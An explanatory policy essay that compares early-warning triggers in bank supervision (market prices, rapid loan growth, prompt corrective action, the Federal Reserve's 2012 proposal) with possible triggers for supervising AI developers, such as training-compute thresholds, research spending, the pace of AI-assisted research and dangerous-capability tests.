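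Bond and colleagues also cite evidence that prices behave this way. In one study, weaker banks' debt rose in price after they received unexpectedly poor examination ratings, presumably because investors expected supervisors to step in. Bond and Goldstein (2009) describe a second difficulty in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*. A trader who discovers that a bank is in trouble has less reason to trade on that information if the government will respond by fixing the bank's problems, so the price reflects less information.

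A supervisor whose own information is fairly good can avoid certain mistakes by watching both share and debt prices, because relying on shares alone can lead to too much intervention and relying on debt alone can lead to too little. Publishing the supervisor's findings before trading has a similar effect, but banks may then give inspectors less access. Neither remedy works if the supervisor's information is poor.

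A prediction market would, in theory, work even then. Traders would buy and sell a contract that pays 1 if the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise. If the bank's price is 105, a contract price near 1 would identify the bank worth 90, and a contract price near 0 would identify the sound one. This works only if everyone can observe and verify the intervention, which rules out the confidential agreements that supervisors often use.

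### Fixed price triggers

PCA was meant to limit supervisors' discretion, so a version based on market prices would naturally use a fixed rule, such as rescuing a bank whenever its price falls below 100. This rule has no consistent outcome for the bank worth 90 without a rescue. If investors expect a rescue, they pay 105, so the price is above 100 and no rescue happens. If they expect no rescue, they pay 90, which triggers one.

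By contrast, when a triggered restriction harms shareholders, investors' expectations can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a bank is worth 100 without a restriction and 70 with one, and the restriction applies automatically if its price falls below 80. If investors expect no restriction, the price stays at 100 and the bank is left alone. If they expect one, the price drops to 70 and triggers it. A rumour could therefore determine the outcome, and someone who had bet against the bank would profit from starting one.

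Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, studied bonds that turn into shares when a bank's share price falls to a set level. They found that the bonds have a single, predictable price only if investors expect the conversion to transfer no value between shareholders and bondholders. That condition would prevent the conversion from punishing a bank for taking too much risk. An escalation ladder has the same difficulty, because its restrictions are supposed to be costly to the company.

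A supervisor who uses judgement can avoid the second problem. Bond and colleagues show that when an intervention lowers the value of the traded security, as a forced sale of assets can, a weaker bank always has a lower price, so the supervisor can infer the bank's condition from the price and act only where action is justified. However, this restores the discretion that allowed forbearance. A supervisor who commits in advance to a rule based on price alone can prevent a breakdown in trading, but in the rescue example would make the wrong choice across a range of bank values at least 15 wide.

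*A New Capital Regulation for Large Financial Institutions* (Hart and Zingales, 2011) offers a compromise based on credit default swaps. A bank would have to hold enough equity to keep the price of its swaps below a set level. If the price rose above that level, the bank would have to issue new shares or face intervention, much as a broker demands more cash from a customer whose investments have lost value. The bank would act first, and a fall in the swap price would show that investors thought the new capital sufficient. The supervisor would rely less on interpreting the price, but the price would still partly reflect what investors expected the bank and the supervisor to do.

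### The Federal Reserve's 2012 proposal

The United States came close to adopting market triggers in the early-intervention rule that Congress ordered after the 2008 crisis, in section 166 of the Dodd-Frank Act, and that the Federal Reserve never finalised. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards and Early Remediation Requirements for Covered Companies* (2012) proposed a ladder with four levels. The response to a market signal was much weaker than the response to falling capital:

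| Signal | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | Any one indicator above its threshold over 22 business days | An internal report within 30 days on whether to escalate |
| Capital | Total capital from 8% to just under 10% of risk-weighted assets | Dividends and share buybacks capped at half of recent net income, growth limited to 5%, approval needed for takeovers |
| Stress test | Highest-quality capital between 3% and 5% in a simulated severe downturn | The same limits |
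| Capital | Total capital from 6% to just under 8% | No dividends or growth, a freeze on senior executives' pay, and a duty to raise capital |

The Federal Reserve was willing to attach binding limits to a forecast, as the stress test shows, and to repeated failures in risk management. It did not attach them to market prices, because prices could produce false and missed alarms, and because investors would adjust to their use and make them less revealing, which is the feedback problem. The Federal Reserve left open the possibility of stronger market triggers once it had more experience, and asked the public whether a price should move a company directly to the second level.

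It proposed six indicators. Two, the price of credit default swaps and the spread on subordinated debt, came from debt markets. The other four used share or option prices to estimate measures such as the chance of default within a year. Each indicator had a moving threshold, based on the past five years of data for the company and its low-risk peers. Five also had a fixed threshold, calculated mainly from data for 2000 to 2006. The fixed threshold for credit default swaps was 44 basis points, or 0.44% of the insured debt per year.

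These thresholds would have produced many alarms. The swap threshold was set at the 80th percentile, so a fifth of the daily prices in a sample that ended before the crisis were already above it, and a company needed to cross only one of the five fixed thresholds to come under review. Using the median over 22 business days would have filtered out brief jumps but delayed the alarm. After a sudden and lasting rise, the median would take about 12 business days to cross the threshold, and the report could take another 30 days. Nearly seven weeks could therefore pass before anyone had to decide on a restriction, which is far too slow for a run on deposits.

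The Federal Reserve extended the idea to foreign banks in *Enhanced Prudential Standards and Early Remediation Requirements for Foreign Banking Organizations* (2012). Even if the rule for US companies had taken effect, a market-price warning about Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 would only have required supervisors to review a bank they were already criticising.

### Prices for AI developers

A supervisor of AI developers would have fewer prices to watch. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are publicly traded, but they get most of their revenue from advertising, so a dangerous model might barely affect their share prices. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose business is AI models, have raised money from private investors for most of their history. Funding rounds can be many months apart, and investors negotiate the price using information the company gives them. A stock-market listing provides a daily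 price, but that price reflects expected profit.

This is a more basic problem than the lack of data. Share prices reflect what investors expect to lose, and most of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on other people. If $p$ is the probability of a disaster, $H$ the total harm, $L$ the damages that courts would make the developer pay and $V$ the developer's value, then:

$$\text{expected loss to the public} = pH \qquad \text{expected loss to shareholders} \approx p \times \min(L, V)$$

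The second expression stops at $V$ because shareholders cannot lose more than their investment. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion could cause a disaster costing $2 trillion. If the chance of disaster within a year rises from 1% to 2%, the expected harm grows by $20 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders grows by at most $2 billion, or 1% of the company's value. Shares often move that much in a day for no clear reason. If courts could not trace the harm to the developer, the price might not fall at all. It could rise, because the hacking skill that makes a model dangerous may also attract customers.

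Debt prices have the same limit and are even less sensitive, since lenders lose money only if the developer cannot repay them. Either price might also fall for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the developer losing customers to a rival.

Liability insurance premiums are closer to what a supervisor needs, because the insurer pays for harm to others. In the same example, a policy that covered up to $1 billion of the damage would have an expected cost of $10 million at a 1% risk and $20 million at 2%, so the insurer's expected cost doubles, whereas the share price moves by 1%. But the policy covers only a small part of a $2 trillion disaster, and insurers have no past disasters of this kind to use in estimating $p$. If the insurer sets its premium once a year, the signal could also arrive up to 12 months late. A refusal to insure a developer might be more informative than a modest rise in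 its premium, unless insurers were refusing the whole industry.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance for AI developers, and punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the risk of disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil wants to make developers more careful, not to give a supervisor a trigger. But if courts adopted these proposals, developers would pay for more of the harm they cause others, which would make premiums and share prices better signals of risk.

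Forecasting markets could price the harm directly, for example with a contract that pays if an AI-assisted attack causes more than $1 billion of damage this year. They would not depend on whether a developer is publicly traded or legally liable. However, the best-informed traders would be the developer's own staff, whom confidentiality and trading rules may keep out. In a small market, a competitor might also be able to push up the price cheaply and trigger a costly restriction on its rival. Traders would have little reason to price the risk of a catastrophe severe enough to stop markets working, because they would gain nothing from predicting it correctly.

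## Rapid growth as a warning sign in banks

Bank supervisors can treat rapid growth as a warning, although plenty of sound banks also grow fast. Investors often welcome a bank's growth while it is taking the risks that later ruin it, as Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders did in 2021. Every bank reports its loans and total assets each quarter, whether or not its shares are traded, and the growth usually comes years before the losses. *Off-Site Surveillance Systems*, a chapter of the FDIC's 1997 study of the 1980s banking crisis, reports that supervisors whom the FDIC interviewed about that decade's failures repeatedly named rapid loan growth as a precursor.

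### From fast lending to failure

A bank that wants to grow quickly can charge less than its rivals for the same risk, or lend to people its rivals turn down. Either way, it gains customers well before the loans go bad. One supervisor described to the FDIC how this usually unfolds. For up to two years, the bank lends aggressively, with lenient standards and weak internal controls, and often concentrates on one type of loan. If a supervisor asks about the growth, managers point to their excellent earnings. Over the next year or two, more borrowers fall behind, and the bank props up its profits with one-off income until its reserves for bad loans prove too small. Heavy losses follow for up to another year, while the bank cuts dividends and staff and sells assets. It then either fails or recovers after drastic changes.

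New loans make a bank look healthier for a while, because borrowers rarely default straight away. In this invented example, a bank starts with $1,000 million of loans, of which $20 million are bad. It expands by 40% a year for two years and then stops. The new borrowers are weaker, and 5% of the new loans go bad two years after the bank makes them. The old bad loans stay on the books.

| Year | Loans ($ million) | Bad loans ($ million) | Bad loans as a share of all loans |
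|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1,400 | 20 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1,960 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1,960 | 40 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 1,960 | 68 | 3.5% |

The share of bad loans halves while the bank is making its worst loans. If the bank had kept growing by 40% a year, the share would still have been only 1.8% in year 4. The share of bad loans was a good warning sign before 2008, but a bank can keep it low by growing faster, at least until it runs out of borrowers or funds.

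Meanwhile, fees and interest on the new loans raise profits immediately, and any profit the bank does not pay out as dividends adds to its capital. Because assets grow too, the capital ratio may not rise, but it can stay well above the minimum. FDIC researchers compared banks that failed in 1986 or 1987 with banks that survived. In 1982, equity was 8.29% of assets at the banks that later failed and 8.84% at the survivors. Both figures were above the level that 1990s rules treated as well capitalized. The ratio at the failing banks then fell to 6.85% in 1984 and 4.86% in 1985.

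A bank's controls can also lag behind its size, and sometimes managers loosen them to grow. In 1976 Continental Illinois decided to concentrate its lending in fast-growing parts of the economy and made loans much easier to approve. Its managers soon set a goal of becoming one of the three largest commercial lenders in the country. The bank was rescued in 1984, eight years after it changed its strategy.

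Finally, loans can grow faster than a bank's ordinary deposits. The bank must then rely on noncore funding, such as fixed-term deposits and borrowing from financial markets, which costs more and is more sensitive to signs of trouble. The FDIC's *The Banking Crises of the 1980s and Early 1990s*, the summary chapter of the same study, recounts that many weak savings institutions in the 1980s funded rapid lending with deposits gathered by brokers. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) find in *Failing Banks* that at US banks that failed after 1959, noncore funding rose by 18% of assets in the ten years before failure. Losses may explain part of that increase, because banks also use noncore funding to cover them.

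### How fast-growing banks performed later

*Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, by Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2018), tested the pattern on listed US banks between 1973 and 2014. The detailed results in their 2016 working paper cover 664 banks, each with at least $2 billion of assets in 2013 dollars. The economists ranked the banks each year by loan growth over the previous three years and compared the fastest-growing 25% with the slowest-growing 25%.

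At the end of the three years, the fast growers looked better than the slow growers. Their annual profit was higher by 0.21% of assets, a large gap when the average bank earned 0.77%. They also set aside less for bad loans, by 0.38% of their loans, when the average was 0.68%. Three years later, both differences had reversed. The fast growers' profit was lower by 0.16% of assets, and the amount they set aside for bad loans was higher by 0.17% of loans.

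The fast growers' shares also returned 7.4 percentage points a year less than the slow growers' over the next three years, or 4.3 points less after adjusting for the returns of similar banks. Their share prices were about 5 percentage points more likely to collapse over two or three years, but there was no such difference over one year. A collapse here means a return among the worst 5% in the sample.

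The low reserves suggest that the banks did not recognise how risky their new loans were. Managers may have been too optimistic, rewarded loan officers for volume, or known about the risk and hidden it. Fahlenbrach and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations. Outside the banks, stock analysts consistently overestimated the fast growers' future earnings.

These results also show which kinds of growth are the stronger warning signs. Growth over three years predicted poor returns much better than growth over one year. Loan growth mattered, while growth in a bank's other assets added no predictive power. Loans that a bank made itself were a worse sign than loans it acquired through mergers. The banks that grew fastest through their own lending returned 6.4 percentage points a year less than those that grew slowest, while the banks that grew most by merger returned 3.7 points less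 than those that did not merge. Profits did not deteriorate after mergers the way they did after a bank's own lending boom.

### Growth before failures

Supervisors mainly want to prevent bank failures rather than poor returns. Correia and colleagues studied failures using the accounts of 37,361 US banks from 1863 to 2024, of which 5,120 failed. Failing banks' assets grew by 34% after inflation between the tenth and the third year before failure, then shrank in the last two years. Most of the growth came from lending, and in the period since 1959 property loans grew fastest. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports the researchers as saying that fast growth commonly preceded failures both with and without a run on deposits.

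The 34% figure describes only banks that failed, so it does not show how unusual their growth was. When Correia and colleagues compared all banks, those that had grown fastest and those that had shrunk most were the most likely to fail over the next three to five years. Slow growth predicted failure within the next year better than fast growth did, because the boom had usually ended by the time a bank was that close to failing.

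Growth also adds little to a short-range forecast. Economists often score such forecasts by the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen failing bank as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. In forecasts of bank failures up to a year ahead, using data since 1959, a model with only earnings and funding scored 0.954. With growth and the state of the economy added, it scored 0.953. Losses are already visible that close to failure, so growth is useful mainly as a long-range warning.

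The FDIC's study of the 1980s gives growth less weight. In 1982, banks that failed four or five years later were growing by 13.9% a year, and the survivors by 12.1%. The gap is small, although Fahlenbrach and colleagues also found one year's growth to be a weak predictor. The FDIC's researchers tested eight measures on banks at five dates between 1980 and 1988. The best long-range predictor was always the share of a bank's assets held as loans. Growth came second at only one of the five dates, and only among the banks with the most loans.

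Booms in the surrounding economy had a much clearer link to failure. The FDIC ranked state recessions between 1980 and 1992 by how fast incomes in the state had grown over the previous five years, relative to the country. In the quarter of recessions that followed the fastest growth, an average of 14.4% of banks failed during the recession or the two years after it, against 1.3% in the quarter that followed the slowest. But regional booms cannot explain the whole pattern. Fahlenbrach and colleagues emphasise in a 2017 summary that fast-growing banks did worse regardless of how the national or regional economy performed.

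The lead time can also vary widely. Arizona's economy grew very fast before its 1982 recession, yet none of its banks failed from 1982 through 1984. Most of the state's bank failures came in 1989 and 1990.

### The growth of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature

From 2019 to 2021, total assets grew by 198% at Silicon Valley Bank and by 134% at Signature Bank, according to GAO. The median for 19 banks of similar size was 33%. A supervisor could have seen the full increase in the accounts for the end of 2021, more than 14 months before the two banks failed, and much of it earlier.

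GAO warns that a bank's risk management may not keep pace with rapid growth. Silicon Valley Bank had 17 unresolved supervisory concerns at the end of 2019, three of them about liquidity and risk management, before its assets nearly tripled. A rule that stopped a bank from expanding quickly until it had dealt with such concerns would have applied before that growth began.

A trigger based only on lending might have worked less well, because Silicon Valley Bank put much of its new money into long-term securities. But in the study of listed banks, growth in assets other than loans did not predict poor returns. Supervisors therefore have to choose between loan growth, which has better statistical support, and total asset growth, which would have flagged Silicon Valley Bank. Two failures also provide no evidence about false alarms, and the peer-group median does not show whether other banks grew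 as quickly and survived.

### False alarms

Most fast-growing banks do not fail. There were about 200 listed banks in a typical year, so a trigger set at the fastest-growing quarter would flag about 50 a year. Fast growth is also often temporary. Of the 596 banks with enough data, 256 were in the fastest quarter at some point and in the slowest at another.

Bank failures are so rare that even predictors far better than growth alone produce many false alarms. A model by Correia and colleagues, which combines earnings, funding, growth and economic conditions, could identify 92% of the banks that would fail within a year while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. About 0.34% of banks in that sample failed in a given year. Among 10,000 banks, the model would therefore flag about 31 of the 34 that failed that year and nearly 1,000 that did not, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.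 Growth alone, used to predict failure several years ahead, would be even less accurate.

A bank may be growing because its region is prospering or because it serves customers better than its rivals. The FDIC accepts that growth can be a sound strategy if a bank also adds capital, keeps its lending standards high and manages its risks. An automatic cap on growth would penalize banks for succeeding and would harm good borrowers too. It could also protect established banks from competition.

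Choosing the threshold is also difficult. A trigger that compares a bank with its peers will miss a boom in which they all expand together. A fixed limit avoids this, but fires much more often in some periods than in others. In the fastest-growing quarter of banks, the typical bank's annual growth, including mergers, was nearly 40% in the late 1990s and less than 20% after the 2008 crisis.

### Rules that act on growth

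US law treats asset growth as a safety issue. Section 39, the companion to PCA, requires supervisors to set a standard for asset growth. Under the guidelines they adopted in 1995, a bank should grow prudently and consider how stable its new funding is, how much risk the growth adds and how it affects capital. The guidelines set no maximum growth rate.

If a bank breaches the standard, the supervisor may require a plan to correct the problem, and must issue an order if the bank fails to submit an acceptable plan or carry it out. Under Section 39, if a bank that has recently undergone "extraordinary growth" leaves a breach uncorrected, the supervisor must also impose at least one further restriction, such as a limit on growth. No particular growth rate automatically triggers a restriction.

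Other rules act on growth only after a bank has weakened. PCA limits the growth of undercapitalized banks, and in 1989 and 1991 Congress restricted troubled banks' use of brokered deposits. The FDIC also has a Growth Monitoring System, based on banks' quarterly reports, that helps it decide which banks need extra attention from supervisors.

Restrictions triggered by rapid growth would need to stay in force after growth slows. At the banks that failed in 1986 or 1987, annual asset growth slowed from 13.9% in 1982 to 9.9% in 1984, and by 1986 their assets were shrinking by 5.5%. If restrictions had lapsed once growth returned to normal, these banks would have been free of them just as their losses were mounting.

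According to the FDIC, a bank can take up to five years to fail after a lending boom begins. Many banks crossed PCA's capital thresholds only in their last months, but a supervisor who waits for three years of growth data could still have as much as two years to act. That is enough time to inspect the new loans before imposing any restrictions, and an inspection burdens a sound bank much less than a cap on its lending. The inspection is necessary because most banks flagged for rapid growth will survive.

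## Training compute and the pace of development

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the earliest signal in this field because a developer has to secure the computers before it can train anything. It is the nearest equivalent to rapid loan growth at a bank, which appears in the accounts years before the losses do. But it is a crude signal because it does not measure what the finished model can do.

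### Counting the operations

A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

$$C = N \times s \times t \times u$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ is the top speed of each chip in operations per second, $t$ is the training time in seconds, and $u$ is the share of top speed that the chips achieve in practice. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week, it performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

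Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of these chips at 40% of their top speed. Each week they perform

$$10{,}000 \times (312 \times 10^{12}) \times 604{,}800 \times 0.4 \approx 7.5 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. The total passes $10^{25}$, the threshold in EU law, during the fourteenth week. Reaching $10^{26}$, the figure in several US proposals, would take the same chips about two and a half years, so a developer aiming for it would need many more chips or faster ones.

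The developer knows all four quantities, at least roughly, before it starts. During training it can keep a running total, and the company that owns the data centre can confirm how many chips ran and for how long without seeing the model. If the developer in the example books its chips eight weeks ahead for a 16-week run and tells the supervisor two weeks after booking, the supervisor has 22 weeks before training ends. If the developer instead reports two weeks after the total passes $10^{25}$, the supervisor has less than one week.

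Deciding which operations to count is harder. Developers pre-train a model on a very large body of data, then improve it in post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning, one form of post-training, usually took about 1% as much compute and developers repeat it many times. That was reasonable in 2024, but in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reported industry estimates that post-training took 10% to 20% of total training compute, and many observers expected its share to grow.

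They list other questions that a legal definition has to settle. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and the definition has to say whether the compute used for the data or the failed run counts. If models one day learn continuously while customers use them, it would also have to say whether all that use counts as training. Different answers could put the same model above the threshold in one US state and below it in another, and would give developers room to count compute in whatever way keeps their totals low.

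### The legal thresholds

Crossing a current compute threshold mainly obliges a developer to report, test and plan. No current threshold triggers restrictions on the developer's business the way a step in prompt corrective action does for a bank.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Status |
|---|---:|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report incidents | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
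| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | $10^{26}$ | Notify the government of planned or ongoing training and share safety-test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | $10^{26}$, plus $100 million in computing costs | Submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid critical harms | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | $10^{26}$, with most duties limited to developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and report assessments of catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
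| Anthropic's draft federal bill (2026) | $10^{25}$, according to a critic | Test models, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators | Early draft |

The EU rule has the clearest early-warning duty. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will, and must explain how it estimated the figure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

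According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the training compute total in California includes fine-tuning and other later changes to the model. Tam's *United States* reports that New York's frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, while several bills in Congress that would require audits or testing have not become law.

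Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Commission could do so without new legislation. MLex reports that France and Germany want the threshold raised to spare local companies.

The same dispute has reached Washington. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in Anthropic's draft bill would burden small developers. Leading models now use about $10^{27}$ operations, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). But the policy framework behind the bill covers a developer only if its yearly AI revenue also exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts'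 *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the bill keeps that condition, most start-ups will be exempt whatever the compute threshold.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute only to identify models that deserve a closer look, and for using tests of the model itself to decide which safety measures it needs. Their main evidence is scaling laws, statistical relationships in which models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capability, which can bring greater risk. Each of these connections is loose, but compute costs little to measure, and a developer that uses less of it to avoid the rules will usually end up with a weaker model.

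Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that decisions would ideally be based on estimates of the risk itself, but that such estimates are still very unreliable. Capability tests are a better guide than compute, but nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet. The paper calls compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommends it only because it is available early.

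Filtering models by training compute also saves money. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a filter, a regulator would have to require expensive safety tests for every new model, including thousands that plainly don't pose the risks being tested for. Other filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after a model is released.

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument that better data, better training methods and new designs can all raise capability without more compute. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats in images, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Among language models, Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B,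 which has more than 20 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Risk also depends on how people use a model, which a count of operations does not measure.

These examples are a weaker argument against a filter than they look. A model's parameter count does not determine its training compute, because a developer can train a small model for longer on more data. The winning models were also newer than the ones they beat. The comparisons therefore show that a given capability takes less compute over time, but not that it first appears in a model trained with little compute. Cohere also has a commercial interest, as some of its examples are its own small models.

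### What the reasoning models changed

A more serious challenge came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini, that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini almost certainly used less than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold SB 1047 had set to cover the generation after GPT-4. The bill would therefore have missed a model with some of the abilities, such as coding, that matter most for cyberattacks.

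Reasoning models also perform better when they are given more computing power during use. A customer can therefore get better results from a model after training has ended, and a measure that covers only training will not change.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although exact figures are not public. OpenAI had found it more productive to expand post-training, and new post-training techniques could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount as before on post-training.

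In the two and a half years after GPT-4 appeared, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, and the models that used the most were often not the best. Transformer wrote in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most compute, but within a year this was no longer true.

Epoch AI expected the break to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total. Developers would then have to increase total compute again. The figure of about $10^{27}$ for leading models in late 2026 fits that forecast, though it is only a rough estimate.

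Training compute has worked better for choosing which models to test than for deciding how tightly to restrict them. A low threshold such as the EU's can still identify most models worth testing, although many harmless ones are tested too. Tightening restrictions at $10^{25}$, $10^{26}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP would have been a mistake, because GPT-4.5 could have faced tighter restrictions than the more capable GPT-5. Test results have to determine how severe the restrictions should be.

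### How a fixed threshold ages

Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, improves every year. If it improves by a factor of $g$ each year, a capability that first needs $C_0$ operations needs only

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

after $t$ years. Estimates of $g$ vary, so it is worth comparing a gain of 3x a year with one of 6x. Suppose that a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU threshold.

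| Years after the skill first appears | Operations needed at 3x a year | Operations needed at 6x a year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 1 | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 3 | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ |

The first model with the skill exceeds the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold. If training efficiency improves 3x a year, a developer can train a new model with the same skill below the threshold after about 2.1 years. At 6x a year, this takes about 1.3 years. These estimates exclude gains from better post-training, which Heim and Koessler put at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute and which could shorten these times.

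To keep covering models with the skill, the supervisor would have to cut the compute threshold by a factor of 9 over two years at the slower rate, or 36 at the faster one. Training compute is also growing, by about fourfold a year according to Heim and Koessler, so even an unchanged threshold covers more models each year. A falling threshold could soon cover far more models than the supervisor has staff to examine.

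This explains why sensible people disagree about whether to raise or lower the EU threshold. A supervisor looking for new dangers should raise it so that staff can concentrate on the few models that go beyond anything already tested, while a supervisor trying to contain a known danger should lower it as that danger gets cheaper to reproduce. A single threshold cannot do both, and one based on compute is better suited to finding new dangers. Even that advantage may not last, because Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that frontier capabilities will be widely available within a year.

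Measuring effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for better methods, would in principle keep thresholds from becoming outdated as methods improve. But someone would have to estimate the efficiency of each developer's methods, many of which are secret, and the measure would lose the simplicity that makes compute attractive.

### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose supervising companies, as bank supervisors do, instead of making decisions model by model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a developer can also meet this trigger before training begins.

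In 2025, spending would have been a better indicator of the pace of development than training compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Much of the money went to experiments, which a single model's training compute doesn't include.

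A company-wide trigger also covers dangers that no single model creates. A developer might let a rival state steal a powerful training method, or run hundreds of small models as one system that is dangerous even though each model is under the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if the law applied only to models with proven dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

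A spending threshold identifies whom to supervise but gives little idea of when to act, because a large developer will cross $1 billion once and probably stay above it. The threshold could also miss a small company that builds on methods others have paid to discover. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller developers may pose catastrophic risk in the future (quoted in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025).

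The effect of combining compute and revenue thresholds depends on whether developers must exceed both or either one. SB 53 imposes its main duties only on developers that exceed both, which spares small companies but makes the law more likely to miss dangerous models. A law that covered developers exceeding either threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but burden more developers of harmless ones.

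### Pace as a separate signal

How fast a developer is improving its models matters separately from how capable they are. The pace could rise sharply if AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a piece of work when it takes the main role and people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their judgement could affect the result, and no one outside the company has confirmed it.

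The measure describes who does the work, which is different from how quickly the work gets done. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time and go about 1.35 times as fast:

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

The true figure could be higher if Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or lower if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run, since faster programming does not create more chips. By September, progress had shown no sign of a sustained doubling in speed. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But the index covers finished models, so it may not show a change inside a company until months later.

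Even a speed-up well short of doubling could matter to a supervisor. If models improve $s$ times as fast, the time between a warning and the danger shrinks from $L$ to $L/s$, while the delays $d$ in reporting, deciding and enforcing stay the same:

$$U = \frac{L}{s} - d$$

In the earlier example, a hacking test gives 120 days' warning and the delays with monthly reporting come to 85 days, which leaves 35 to spare. If development is 1.35 times as fast, only about 4 days remain. If it is twice as fast, the restriction takes effect 25 days too late, even though the test and the supervisor work as before. The margin disappears when development is about 1.41 times as fast. These figures assume that the whole lead time shrinks, but some of it may not, because criminals still need time to plan an attack.

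Faster development also makes compute thresholds become outdated sooner. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that automated research could find designs that need much less training compute, which would mean a higher $g$ in the efficiency formula.

Anthropic's percentage would make a poor trigger for severe restrictions because the company could lower it by changing how its models rate the work. A supervisor could more safely use it to decide how often a developer must report and test. If development in the example moved at twice the current speed, the supervisor would have to cut the total delay from 85 days to under 60, or lower the warning threshold on the hacking test enough to make up the lost time.

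## Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities

Training compute helps a supervisor choose which models to examine, but only a test can show whether a model can help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. Developers already promise that if these dangerous-capability evaluations show a model has reached a certain level of ability, they will add safeguards, or stop development until they have them. These thresholds are AI's closest equivalent to the capital thresholds in prompt corrective action (PCA), except that each developer writes its own, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

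### From a harm scenario to a threshold

Koessler and colleagues would first have someone, ideally a regulator, decide how much risk of harm is acceptable. Analysts would then map the steps between a model's abilities and the harm, and estimate how able the model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give the example of a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of success by a given amount.

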